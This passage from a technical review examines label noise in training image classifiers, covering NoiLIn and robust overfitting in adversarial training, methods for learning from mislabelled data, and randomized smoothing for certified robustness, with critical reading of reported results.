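They suggest that label flips in the learning step work like data augmentation, because the network meets different versions of the data in each epoch. To support this, they recorded the loss and gradient size for 30 training images over 120 epochs, and both varied more with flips than without. But changing an image's label necessarily changes its loss, so this extra variation doesn't show that variety prevents robust overfitting.

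### Raising the noise rate during training

NoiLIn starts with little noise and adds more when validation robustness falls. It sets aside 1,000 training images for validation, and each epoch then has four steps:

1. Flip a share of the training labels at random, starting with 5%.
2. Run one epoch of adversarial training, using the flipped labels in both the attack and the learning step.
3. Attack the validation images with ten-step PGD and record the robust accuracy.
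4. Add up the latest 11 robust accuracies. If the sum is lower than it was one epoch earlier, multiply the noise rate by 1.1, up to a maximum of 0.6.

The two sums in step 4 share 10 of their 11 terms, so the noise rate rises whenever robust accuracy is lower than it was 11 epochs earlier. With only 1,000 validation images, small random differences in accuracy can trigger an increase, and the algorithm never lowers the rate. Going from 0.05 to 0.6 takes 27 increases.

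Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training needs label noise rates of 0.4 or more to reduce robust overfitting. DisturbLabel used rates of at most 0.2 for most of its results in ordinary training. Even at a rate of 0.6, the correct label is by far the one an image receives most often over the whole run.

The method adds little computation to a run. Attacking the validation images increases the number of gradient computations by about 2%, and early stopping needs a similar check. One epoch with a ResNet-18 took about 256 seconds on a single graphics card, so 120 epochs take about eight and a half hours. However, the developer has to choose four settings: the initial rate, the maximum rate, the multiplier and the number of epochs in the sum. Zhang and colleagues used a different maximum and multiplier for one of the other training methods they tested, so tuning may take several runs.

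### ResNet-18 results and label smoothing

The table compares NoiLIn with label smoothing on CIFAR-10. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and "robust" means accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, last | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 81.97 | 84.76 | 48.09 | 43.30 |
| Smoothing of 0.1, learning step only | 82.76 | 85.15 | 48.60 | 43.44 |
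| Smoothing of 0.1, both steps | 82.28 | 84.34 | 48.44 | 44.59 |
| Smoothing on NoiLIn's schedule, both steps | 82.68 | 85.20 | 48.68 | 45.23 |
| NoiLIn | 82.97 | 83.86 | 48.74 | 47.93 |

NoiLIn raises robust accuracy by 4.63 percentage points at the last checkpoint but by only 0.65 at the best. The smaller gain is 65 of the 10,000 test images, and Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error for it. They also chose the best checkpoint by its robust accuracy on those same images, which makes every method's "best" figure slightly too high. This may favour NoiLIn, because its robust accuracy stays near its peak for many epochs, giving it more chances of a lucky result.

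At the best checkpoint, label smoothing does almost as well as NoiLIn, so a developer who plans to stop early could use smoothing instead of random labels.

At the last checkpoint, NoiLIn is clearly better. It is still 2.70 points ahead of smoothing that follows NoiLIn's schedule, which is the fairest comparison because the average label is the same. This suggests that the randomness of the flips prevents robust overfitting. Randomness also seemed to explain DisturbLabel's advantage over smoothing in ordinary training.

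The two methods are equivalent on average in ordinary training, but not exactly equivalent here. When labels are also flipped in the attack step, each possible label leads to a different attack. The average of these worst-case losses is at least as large as the worst case of the average loss, so NoiLIn trains against a somewhat different set of attacks, which could explain some of its advantage.

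The learning rate schedule also affects the results. With a cyclical learning rate, NoiLIn reached 49.05% at both the best and the last checkpoint, so there was no need to select one. When the rate was instead reduced several times, its best result was 47.50%, below the baseline in the table. Zhang and colleagues didn't report ordinary adversarial training under these schedules, so it is unclear how much the flips contributed.

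Zhang and colleagues also tried pair flips, which always replace a class with the same neighbouring class. At the last checkpoint, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack was 56.27%, compared with 45.12% for ordinary adversarial training, but the accuracy of pair flips under AutoAttack was only 46.59%. Most of the apparent gain came from weakening the C&W attack rather than making the network more robust. C&W works on the gap between the raw scores for the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, and Zhang and colleagues explain that the flips shrink this gap, which weakens the gradients the attack relies on.

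### Larger networks and rival remedies

Zhang and colleagues also trained Wide ResNets, which are much larger, using standard adversarial training, TRADES and TRADES-AWP. The 2019 paper on natural and boundary error introduced TRADES, and TRADES-AWP also trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights. For standard adversarial training and TRADES, they compared NoiLIn with temporal ensembling, which adds a second training objective that discourages overconfident predictions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy again measured under AutoAttack.

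| Training method | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, last | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.00 | 87.13 | 51.06 | 45.29 |
| Standard + temporal ensembling | 85.84 | 86.25 | 52.21 | 50.32 |
| Standard + NoiLIn | 85.92 | 86.43 | 52.50 | 50.62 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 85.16 | 52.54 | 47.95 |
| TRADES + temporal ensembling | 85.25 | 85.78 | 52.56 | 50.09 |
| TRADES + NoiLIn | 84.39 | 85.89 | 53.14 | 50.16 |
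| TRADES-AWP | 84.48 | 84.96 | 55.88 | 54.91 |
| TRADES-AWP + NoiLIn | 86.69 | 87.13 | 56.12 | 55.89 |

With standard adversarial training, NoiLIn raises robust accuracy at the best checkpoint by 1.44 points but lowers clean accuracy by 1.08 points. Temporal ensembling's results differ from these by about 0.3 points, which is close to the standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues argue that NoiLIn is simpler because it needs fewer settings and no additional objective. That seems fair, but the simplicity doesn't make the network more robust.

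Early stopping, which keeps the standard network's best checkpoint, gives 51.06% robust and 87.00% clean accuracy. A full run with NoiLIn ends lower on both, at 50.62% and 86.43%. Early stopping may also save computation, since *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that robust accuracy peaks immediately after the first reduction in the learning rate, which comes at epoch 60 of 120 in Zhang and colleagues' schedule. NoiLIn does better on ResNet-18, where its last checkpoint matches the early-stopped baseline on robust accuracy and is 1.9 points higher on clean accuracy.

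NoiLIn's strongest result is with TRADES-AWP, where it raises clean accuracy by 2.21 points at the best checkpoint, several times the standard deviation, without reducing robust accuracy. TRADES-AWP already has little robust overfitting, so NoiLIn mainly improves its clean accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The TRADES loss is

cross-entropy on the clean image + 6 × the difference between the predictions on the clean and attacked images,

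and only the first part uses the label. Flips therefore leave the part that promotes robustness alone. This may explain why TRADES loses less clean accuracy than standard adversarial training, but it doesn't explain why accuracy improves with TRADES-AWP. With plain TRADES, clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell by about half a point.

Another experiment added unlabelled images and reached 91.11% clean and 59.91% robust accuracy, compared with 89.69% and 59.53% for an earlier method. Zhang and colleagues took the earlier figures from a public leaderboard instead of running the same training without label flips. Their learning rate schedule or other settings could account for the difference, so this is weak evidence that label noise helps.

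The paper acknowledges that it can explain only intuitively why label noise improves robustness. It also doesn't establish the best noise rate for each epoch, which is why the algorithm relies on a validation set.

### Label noise created by the attacks

Dong and colleagues concluded that adversarial training already contains label noise and that this noise causes robust overfitting, which seems to be the opposite diagnosis. The noise arises because an attack can make an image more ambiguous while the image keeps its original label.

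Suppose a group of near-identical photographs clearly show cats. After an attack, an ideal classifier would give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other classes a total of 0.1. If someone drew the correct labels from these probabilities, 10% of the images would have a class other than cat. Adversarial training labels them all as cats, so by this definition its noise rate is at least about 10%. The labels are too certain, though none looks obviously wrong, because "cat" is still the most likely class.

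Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on this implicit noise rate. With probability at least 1 − d, it is at least

(ε/2)(1 − q)(m/L) − (ε²/4)M − √(log(2/d)/(2N)).

Here q is the average probability of the assigned label for the clean images, L limits how fast the true class probabilities can change with the input, m and M are the smallest and largest curvature of those probabilities, and N is the number of training images. For small ε, the bound grows with the size of the attack and with the ambiguity of the clean images. The bound is uninformative if every clean image is unambiguous, because q is then 1 and the first term disappears. The proof assumes a one-step attack on an ideal classifier, but a second theorem covers real classifiers by subtracting an allowance for their errors.

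The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, kept the altered images fixed and trained a Wide ResNet on them in the ordinary way. The network overfitted prominently when the attack limit was 16/255, but not when it was trained on the original images. Gaussian noise caused no overfitting even at 80/255, where test error was about as high as with the attacks, so harder images alone don't explain the overfitting. In adversarial training itself, overfitting disappeared when the attacks were small or the training set contained only the clearest images.

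The proposed remedy is to correct the labels by training one network adversarially, then training a second on a mixture of the first network's predictions and the original labels. A temperature setting makes the predictions less confident, and a validation set determines both the temperature and the mixing proportions. For CIFAR-10, the temperature was 1.47 and the predictions made up 80% of the mixture. If an attacked image is labeled cat and the first network gives it probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, the label changes from 1 cat and 0 dog to about 0.71 cat and 0.29 dog.

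With a network similar to the ResNet-18 above, this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.35% to 49.05% at the best checkpoint and from 41.42% to 48.80% at the last. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 82.67% to 84.26%. These gains are larger than NoiLIn's, though the training settings differed. The method also needs a second full training run.

### Whether both accounts can be right

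The label noise that NoiLIn injects differs from the implicit label noise it is meant to counter. The implicit noise is in effect fixed, because an image has the same overconfident label in every epoch. NoiLIn's flips are harder to memorise because they are redrawn during training.

Flips can even correct the labels on average. In the cat example, the correct average label assigns 0.9 to cat and spreads 0.1 over the other classes. If that 0.1 is spread evenly, fresh flips at a rate of 0.1 produce exactly this average. Zhang and colleagues found that NoiLIn helps more as the attack limit increases from 8/255 to 16/255, which fits Dong and colleagues' claim that larger attacks create more implicit noise.

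This can't be the whole explanation, because label smoothing produces similar labels on average and does little to prevent robust overfitting. A noise rate of 0.6 also seems far higher than the ambiguity of the attacked images would justify. The flips probably work mostly by interrupting memorisation, whereas Dong and colleagues' method changes the labels the model would memorise. Their labels also depend on the image, so an ambiguous image of a cat can have a label that is partly "dog" while a clear image of a truck keeps a confident one. Uniform smoothing makes both labels equally uncertain.

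If recurring errors are the problem, ordinary labelling mistakes should also harm adversarial training. *Nrat*, a study of datasets with mislabelled examples, reports that performance typically falls as the noise rate rises. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on unusual events in video, argues that wrong labels do more damage in adversarial training than in standard training, because the attacks amplify the mistakes and can prevent the model from converging. NoiLIn's results therefore don't justify tolerating recurring errors in training data.

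### Other explanations and newer methods

Other researchers blame overconfident labels too. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, the source of the temporal ensembling method, appeared at about the same time as NoiLIn. It argues that some images naturally lie close to a decision boundary and that their attacked versions should have low-confidence predictions. *Soften to Defend* (2024) links robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of noisy labels and replaces them with softer ones that the network refines during training.

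Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to particular images. They trained 60 networks of each size, using six training methods with ten random starting points each. At their most robust epoch, all 60 ResNet-18s misclassified the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images, while all 60 of the larger Wide ResNets misclassified only 1,559. The labels of most of these 5,217 images must therefore contain something a larger network can learn, which suggests that the problem lies partly in the network's capacity and not only in the labels.

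They then replaced up to 20% of the images that every ResNet-18 could learn with images that none could. Robust overfitting became more severe as the share of unlearnable images grew. They also prove, for a simple two-layer network and artificial data, that a small number of unlearnable examples can cause the network to memorise random patterns. An attacker can exploit these patterns to drive robust error towards 50%, the same as guessing between two classes. Without the unlearnable examples, robust error approaches zero.

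The main application is adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns from the predictions of a robust teacher instead of the original labels. Students' robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 0.53 points when the teacher was very uncertain about the unlearnable images, and by 7.23 points when the teacher was confident. The uncertain teacher's students finished with 50.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.68% for the confident teacher's, and their clean accuracy was slightly higher too. The two teachers differed in other ways, but across a wider set of public models, teachers that were more uncertain about these images also produced more robust students.

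These results may help explain both NoiLIn's success and its limits. Random flips make the network less likely to fit images it can't learn robustly, but they also change the labels of thousands of images it can learn robustly. A teacher network's uncertainty, by contrast, softens labels mainly on the images that the student network has difficulty learning.

Researchers still don't agree on what causes robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists explanations based on subsets of adversarial examples, the stability of training and the complexity of the functions a network must represent. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* cites label noise as one existing explanation and proposes another, based on the features networks use for different classes.

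Other methods reduce robust overfitting without changing the labels. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) interpolates between sets of network weights and reports 48.80% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a minimal gap between the best and last checkpoints. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives the attacker and the network different objectives. Like NoiLIn, that method performs much better than competing methods at the last checkpoint but comparably with early stopping.

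On robust accuracy alone, NoiLIn's ResNet-18 results are no longer competitive. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs, compared with 48.74% for NoiLIn's best checkpoint under its usual schedule. The 2026 paper uses fast adversarial training, which needs much less computation for the attack step, and adds a safeguard against the sudden collapses in robustness that fast training is prone to. Only one method in the paper's comparison scored higher, and it used several times as much computation.

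## Extra noise added to data that is already mislabelled

Many datasets contain wrong labels before a developer adds any noise. Adding noise can make those errors harder to memorise, and in one MNIST experiment it raised accuracy on clean data from 42.5% to 95.7%. The benefit depends on the errors being scattered, because a network can learn errors that follow a pattern early in training, along with the correct labels. On a large dataset with real labelling errors, a method that corrects labels did better than added noise.

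### Why a network learns the correct labels first

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of cats and symmetric noise at a rate of 0.4. About 600 of them still have the label "cat", and each of the nine other classes appears on about 44. At first the network gives every class a probability of 0.1. Each image pushes a class's score by the label (1 or 0) minus the network's probability. Over all 1,000 images, the net push on the cat score is

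600 × 0.9 − 400 × 0.1 = 500,

while the net push on the dog score is 44 × 0.9 − 956 × 0.1, or about −56. The network therefore soon associates the features that cats share, such as pointed ears, with the label "cat".

Once the network gives these images a probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.044 for each other class, the pushes cancel across the group. A correctly labelled cat still pushes the score for its label up with a strength of 0.4, and a mislabelled one pushes up the score for its wrong label with a strength of 0.96. From this point, the network can lower the loss only by using details peculiar to individual images, and it begins to memorise them. In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs at this noise rate, test accuracy began to fall after about epoch 5.

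Added randomness interferes mostly with this second stage. If each label fluctuates independently, the fluctuations largely average out for a feature that 1,000 images share, shrinking by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000) relative to the signal. They don't average out within an epoch for a detail found in only one image. This is probably how the epoch-wise flips on chest X-rays recovered most of the AUC lost to existing errors.

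### Stochastic label noise

In *Noise against noise*, Chen and colleagues (2021) add small random numbers to the labels instead of flipping them. Their method, stochastic label noise, adds an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation s to each of the label's k entries, one for each class, at every training step. The loss is still cross-entropy. With three classes and s = 0.5, the label (0, 1, 0) might become (0.3, 0.8, −0.6) at one step and have different values at the next.

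The added noise averages zero, so it doesn't change the average gradient. A network that has memorised every wrong label therefore still minimises the average loss, and any benefit must come from the noise's variation around its average. Fresh label flips, by contrast, also make the average label less certain.

The amount of variation depends on how confident the network is. If it gives a class the probability p, the noise in the gradient for that class's raw score has variance

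s²(1 − 2p + kp²).

With ten classes, the standard deviation is 0.95s at p = 0.1 and 2.7s at p = 0.9, so the noise disturbs confident predictions most. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that the method discourages overconfidence and may help training move from sharp solutions to flatter ones. They also report that adding noise directly to the network's weights doesn't reduce the harm from wrong labels.

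*Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2021) includes the method in a comparison on Clothing1M, a set of one million clothing photographs with real labelling errors. The method raised accuracy from 70.2% to 72.3% at the best epoch and from 68.2% to 71.9% at the last. The gain was larger at the last epoch, as expected if the noise delays memorisation. Each step needs only k extra random numbers per image, but the developer has to tune s.

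### Irrelevant images with random labels

Wei and colleagues' own method leaves the training labels alone and adds open-set images, meaning images that belong to none of the classes. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used a collection of 300,000 assorted photographs without any images of CIFAR classes. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 128 training images and 128 irrelevant images.
2. Give each irrelevant image a random label, drawn uniformly from all the classes.
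3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the training images plus w times the loss on the irrelevant ones.

The random labels are fresh, so the same irrelevant photograph may count as a truck in one epoch and a frog in the next.

The idea came from an experiment that gave irrelevant images fixed random labels. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, adding enough of these images raised test accuracy above that of ordinary training. The more images were added, the more slowly the network fitted the existing errors. Wei and colleagues suggest that a network can memorise only so much in a given time, and that the irrelevant images use up some of this capacity. The network eventually memorises a finite set of images with fixed labels, whereas fresh labels continue to use up capacity.

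Their second explanation is that the random labels add variation to the gradient, as in stochastic label noise. This variation rarely conflicts with what the network is learning about the real classes, because the irrelevant images have little in common with the training images. When they instead added CIFAR-like images with fixed random labels, accuracy fell. DisturbLabel improved accuracy at much lower noise levels. Adding as many randomly labelled images as real ones is like using DisturbLabel with α = 50%, which also reduced accuracy.

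A comparison with Outlier Exposure shows that the randomness matters. Outlier Exposure uses the same kind of irrelevant images but trains the network to give every class an equal probability on them, which is the average of the random labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, ordinary training reached 77.9%, Outlier Exposure 78.1% and random labels 86.3%. This result doesn't show which explanation is right. Both predict it, because an equal-probability target is easy to fit and adds no variation.

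The table gives test accuracy in per cent for a Wide ResNet trained for 200 epochs, averaged over the last five epochs and five runs.

| Existing errors | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-10, with | CIFAR-100, without | CIFAR-100, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 0.2 | 86.93 | 91.06 | 64.87 | 68.82 |
| Symmetric, 0.5 | 69.48 | 82.50 | 48.55 | 54.08 |
| Class-conditional, 0.4 | 78.34 | 90.00 | 48.77 | 58.61 |
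| Instance-dependent, 0.4 | 68.39 | 85.37 | 53.94 | 62.45 |

The class-conditional errors in CIFAR-10 affect only five of the ten classes, so the overall noise rate is 0.2. The gains are large, but averaging results over the last five epochs exaggerates them, because a model trained the ordinary way has memorised many errors by then. On Clothing1M, the method's advantage was 4.2 points at the last epoch and 2.3 at the best one. A developer who stops training early would see a gain closer to 2.3 points.

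With equal batches of training and irrelevant images, every step processes twice as many images, which roughly doubles the gradient computation, although Wei and colleagues describe the method as needing little computation. They also tried five values of w, from 0.1 to 5, before the final run. The developer also needs a large collection of irrelevant images, but these don't have to be labelled. The network becomes much better at recognising when an image is unfamiliar. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 13% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 92% after ordinary training.

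### Noise on the inputs

Adding noise to the inputs can make wrong labels harder to memorise, even though it leaves the labels unchanged. In *Feature Noise Boosts DNN Generalization under Label Noise*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) add Gaussian noise to every input value and train on the result with the existing, partly wrong labels.

A chosen share of the labels was redrawn at random from all classes, including the correct one, so redrawing 80% gives a noise rate of 0.72 with ten classes but only 0.4 with two. The table shows test accuracy in per cent on MNIST, on a two-class subset of ImageNet with 800 training images, and on brain scans from people with and without Alzheimer's disease.

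| Labels redrawn | MNIST, plain | MNIST, input noise | ImageNet subset, plain | ImageNet subset, input noise | Scans, plain | Scans, input noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9 | 99.0 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 84.9 | 81.6 |
| 20% | 97.1 | 98.4 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 75.7 | 82.2 |
| 50% | 92.2 | 97.9 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 78.9 |
| 80% | 42.5 | 95.7 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 56.3 | 71.5 |

Input noise helped in every test with wrong labels. But Zeng and colleagues had removed early stopping and dropout from the plain networks, which makes memorisation worse. With 80% of the MNIST labels redrawn, early stopping alone raised accuracy from 42.5% to 88.5%, so it achieved most of the gain without input noise. On the brain scans, early stopping and input noise each reached 71.5%. Combining the two gave 95.8% on MNIST and 72.2% on the scans.

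The type and strength of the noise also matter. With 80% of the MNIST labels redrawn, stronger Gaussian and impulse noise worked well, while stronger blur and artificial snow lowered accuracy. The best strength of Gaussian noise increased with the share of wrong labels, but past a certain point more noise always lowered accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues explain the gain with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the gap between training and test error. With m training examples, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − d, at most

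√((I + log(2√m/d))/(2m)),

where I is the amount of information about the training set that the weights store. They argue that Gaussian noise with variance s² limits the part of I that concerns the inputs to ½·log(1 + E/s²), where E is the mean input value. If E and s² are both 0.5, this is about 0.35 in natural units, or half a bit.

This limit of half a bit is far too low to learn even what a single digit looks like. The formula gives the capacity for one number, but the MNIST training set in these experiments has 50,000 images of 784 pixels each. Multiplying by both figures raises the limit to about 13.6 million natural units and the bound on the error gap to about 12. An error gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound places no useful limit on the gap for these networks.

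A better explanation would also have to distinguish fixed noise from fresh noise, which is redrawn during training. The method, as described, adds its noise before training starts. In Sanyal and colleagues' two-image task, the network could memorise wrong labels because the noise was fixed in this way, so fresh noise should be safer for a developer who wants to prevent memorisation.

### Errors that follow a pattern

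A network can withstand random label errors only if the correct label is still the most common one among similar images. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) derives when this condition fails. If the mislabelled images in each class are equally likely to get any of r wrong labels, an ideal classifier withstands noise rates up to r/(r + 1). This formula gives the limits of 0.9 and 0.5 described earlier (r = 9 and r = 1) and a limit of 0.67 for two possible wrong labels.

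If the errors depend on the input, even a low overall noise rate can be harmful. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong, and the errors all fall within 15% of the images and give the same wrong class. Two thirds of the labels in that group are then wrong. The network learns the wrong class for that group in the first stage of training, from features the images share, so delaying the second stage doesn't help.

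Oyen and colleagues tested the effect of mislabelling on artificial two-dimensional data with up to ten classes. In the worst case, they mislabelled points far from any decision boundary as the most plausible wrong class, which creates a new boundary in the wrong place. Accuracy dropped significantly at noise rates of only 0.1 and 0.2. They also found that methods designed to counter label noise lost accuracy when the label errors depended on the input.

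Wei and colleagues' large gain on instance-dependent noise doesn't contradict this. They based the label errors on a network's prediction mistakes, at an overall rate of 0.4, so most groups of similar images may still have had a majority of correct labels.

There is evidence that the effect of data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered inputs, also depends on the type of error. *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) summarises experiments that Pereira and colleagues published in 2022. With symmetric or class-conditional errors, augmentation improved accuracy substantially, even at a noise rate of 0.8. With semantic errors, which depend on what an image looks like, it improved accuracy only slightly and sometimes reduced it. Pereira and colleagues concluded that the right augmentation can greatly improve robustness but that the best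 choice depends on the dataset. Zheng and Teng say the same results show that augmentation lowered performance in most cases.

Their own contribution is a theory of when augmentation helps. In the simplest version, training tolerates a noise rate e as long as

e < (g − L·a)/(L·b).

Here g is the excess loss the developer will accept, L limits how fast the loss can change, a is the average distance that augmentation moves an input, and b is the average distance between the noisy and correct labels. If g = 0.3 and L = b = 1, training without augmentation tolerates noise rates below 0.3. Augmentation with a = 0.1 lowers the limit to 0.2.

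The term with a remains even if every label is correct. Zheng and Teng therefore describe augmentation as an "uncertainty amplifier" and argue that its risks may outweigh its benefits, with or without label noise. The result doesn't support so strong a claim, because it shows only that an upper limit on the error gets looser, not that the error itself grows. A mirror image of a cat differs from the original at almost every pixel, so a is large, but it still shows a cat and is usually a useful training example. The proof also assumes that the training problem is convex, which isn't true for neural networks.

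One of Zheng and Teng's tests for whether augmentation helps or harms can never give an answer. It compares how far a model's predictions are, on average, from those of the best model without augmentation and from those of the best model with it. If all predictions lie between 0 and v, the test requires these two average distances to differ by at least 2v. Neither distance can be larger than v, so they can't differ by more than v. Zheng and Teng acknowledge that the condition is loose. They ran no experiments, and they warn that their proofs may contain minor errors. The paper is still under peer review.

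A simpler condition in the same paper is more plausible. Augmentation spreads label errors if it moves inputs too far relative to the distance at which predictions start to fail. Wrong labels then end up on altered images that resemble correctly labelled examples of other classes.

### Correcting the labels instead

A developer can also try to find and correct wrong labels instead of making them harder to memorise. DivideMix separates examples that are probably mislabelled from the rest, discards their labels and uses two networks to predict new ones. In Wei and colleagues' Clothing1M comparison, it reached 74.3% accuracy at the best epoch, compared with 72.5% for adding irrelevant images, 72.3% for stochastic label noise and 73.1% for both together. Adding irrelevant images to DivideMix raised its accuracy to 74.9%, so noise can still help a little after correction. These differences are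 small, and Wei and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

On CIFAR-10, the better approach depended on the type of label error. JoCoR trains two networks at once, mainly on examples whose labels both fit easily. At a symmetric noise rate of 0.5, JoCoR reached 88.4% accuracy, adding irrelevant images alone reached 82.5%, and combining the two reached 91.2%. With class-conditional errors, irrelevant images alone did best at 90.0%, compared with 88.1% for the combination and 84.1% for JoCoR. When similar classes are systematically confused, a wrong label can be easy to fit, so JoCoR probably trains on many mislabelled examples.

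Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, argue against cleaning the labels first and training afterwards, because each stage loses information. They prove a lower bound on how often such a two-stage model disagrees with a single model that removes noise and learns at the same time. But the bound is above zero only if the cleaned labels still have more than one bit of uncertainty given the data, which is more than the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the cleaning method assigns one definite label to each example, the bound is uninformative. Disagreement also doesn't show which model is right.

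Their preliminary experiments show that injected noise can reduce accuracy when labels are wrong. The variational information bottleneck adds random noise to a network's internal representation of each input to make the network discard irrelevant detail. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric label noise, this method reached 10.0% accuracy, no better than guessing, while an ordinary ResNet34 reached 79.4%. With 40% class-conditional noise, the bottleneck method reached 73.8% and the ordinary network 77.8%. Restricting what a network retains about its inputs is therefore not enough to protect it from wrong labels.

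### If the labels were correct all along

A developer often doesn't know how many labels are wrong, so may apply one of these methods to data that doesn't need it. When the labels were correct, input noise made no real difference on MNIST, raised accuracy on the ImageNet subset by 6.2 points and lowered it on the brain scans by 3.3 points. The scan test set has only 124 examples, so that loss is about four patients.

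Adding small sets of irrelevant images with fixed random labels to correctly labelled CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy, but the drop disappeared as the sets grew. Training still takes twice the computation per step. Adding CIFAR-like images with random labels lowered accuracy at every set size and made the results vary more between runs.

When a label is correct, stochastic label noise leaves the average target equal to that label, so it shouldn't teach the network anything false. Too large a noise scale s could still slow or destabilise training. The closest case that has been measured is randomly flipping correct labels, with new flips drawn throughout training. This improved accuracy in the DisturbLabel experiments but slightly lowered the AUC on chest X-rays.

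Methods that try to detect wrong labels can do more damage to a correctly labelled dataset. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments with correct labels, early-learning regularisation, which penalises a network for departing from its early predictions, lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 79.1% on the ImageNet subset and from 84.9% to 75.3% on the brain scans. Such a method may suppress rare but correct examples along with the errors.

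## Gaussian noise as the basis of certified predictions, and the models it takes

Training on noisy images makes a network less sensitive to small changes, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction will stay the same under attack. Randomized smoothing provides that guarantee by adding Gaussian noise at prediction time as well. Developers can also apply smoothing to the training set to certify predictions against backdoors, but they must then train hundreds of models instead of one.

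### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn any image classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier with certified predictions. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input image and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value. The base classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

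Let p be the winning class's share of the votes over all possible noise. If p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = s·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, measured in standard deviations above the mean. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

To see why, suppose an attacker changes the image by a distance d, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The worst case is a base classifier with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. Because the winner's side of this boundary holds a share p of the original cloud, the boundary lies s·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the shift it is closer by d, and the winner's share is

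Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations. This stays above one half as long as d is less than R. With p = 0.99 and s = 0.25, for example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the winner's share to 0.87 at worst.

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to networks of any size or design. If the runner-up's share q is also known, the radius is (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which equals R when q = 1 − p. Cohen and colleagues set q to 1 − p in their experiments because most of the losing votes usually went to a single class.

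Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't certify a larger radius, because for any longer change, some base classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. They constructed a smoothed classifier that never changes its answer, but whose certified radius at one input is close to zero. *Position* (2025) compares this kind of certificate with others derived from differential privacy and Rényi divergence, and calls it the best-performing.

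### What the radius covers

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of ℓ2 length 1.0 could take one value from black to white or move 1,000 values by 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Smoothing noise with s = 0.25 is far larger, with a typical length of about 97 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, because the picture has 150,528 colour values.

A certificate for ℓ2 changes covers only some of the attacks that adversarial training usually targets. An attacker who can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 can move the image an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74. A certified radius of 0.5 rules out all attacks of this type only if the limit per value is about 2.3/255 or less.

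### The noise-level trade-off

More noise gives a larger radius only if the base classifier can still recognise the image. With p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58 at s = 0.25 and 1.16 at s = 0.5. But if doubling the noise cuts p to 0.9, the radius is only 0.64, and if p falls below about 0.88, the radius is smaller than it was at s = 0.25.

Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 as the base classifier. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then certified accuracy at four radii, all in per cent.

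| Noise level s | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 | 12 |

These figures come from 500 test images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The loss of clean accuracy is much larger, at 23 points between the lowest and highest noise levels. Even at the lowest level, clean accuracy is below the 74% that Wiemann and colleagues' ordinary ResNet50 reached.

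The trade-off is milder for larger images, because their content remains visible under heavier noise. Cohen and colleagues prove this for a simple case. If a classifier averages every 2 × 2 block of pixels before classifying an image, the averaging halves the noise, so the developer can double s without changing the votes, which doubles the certified radius.

### Why the base model needs noisy training images

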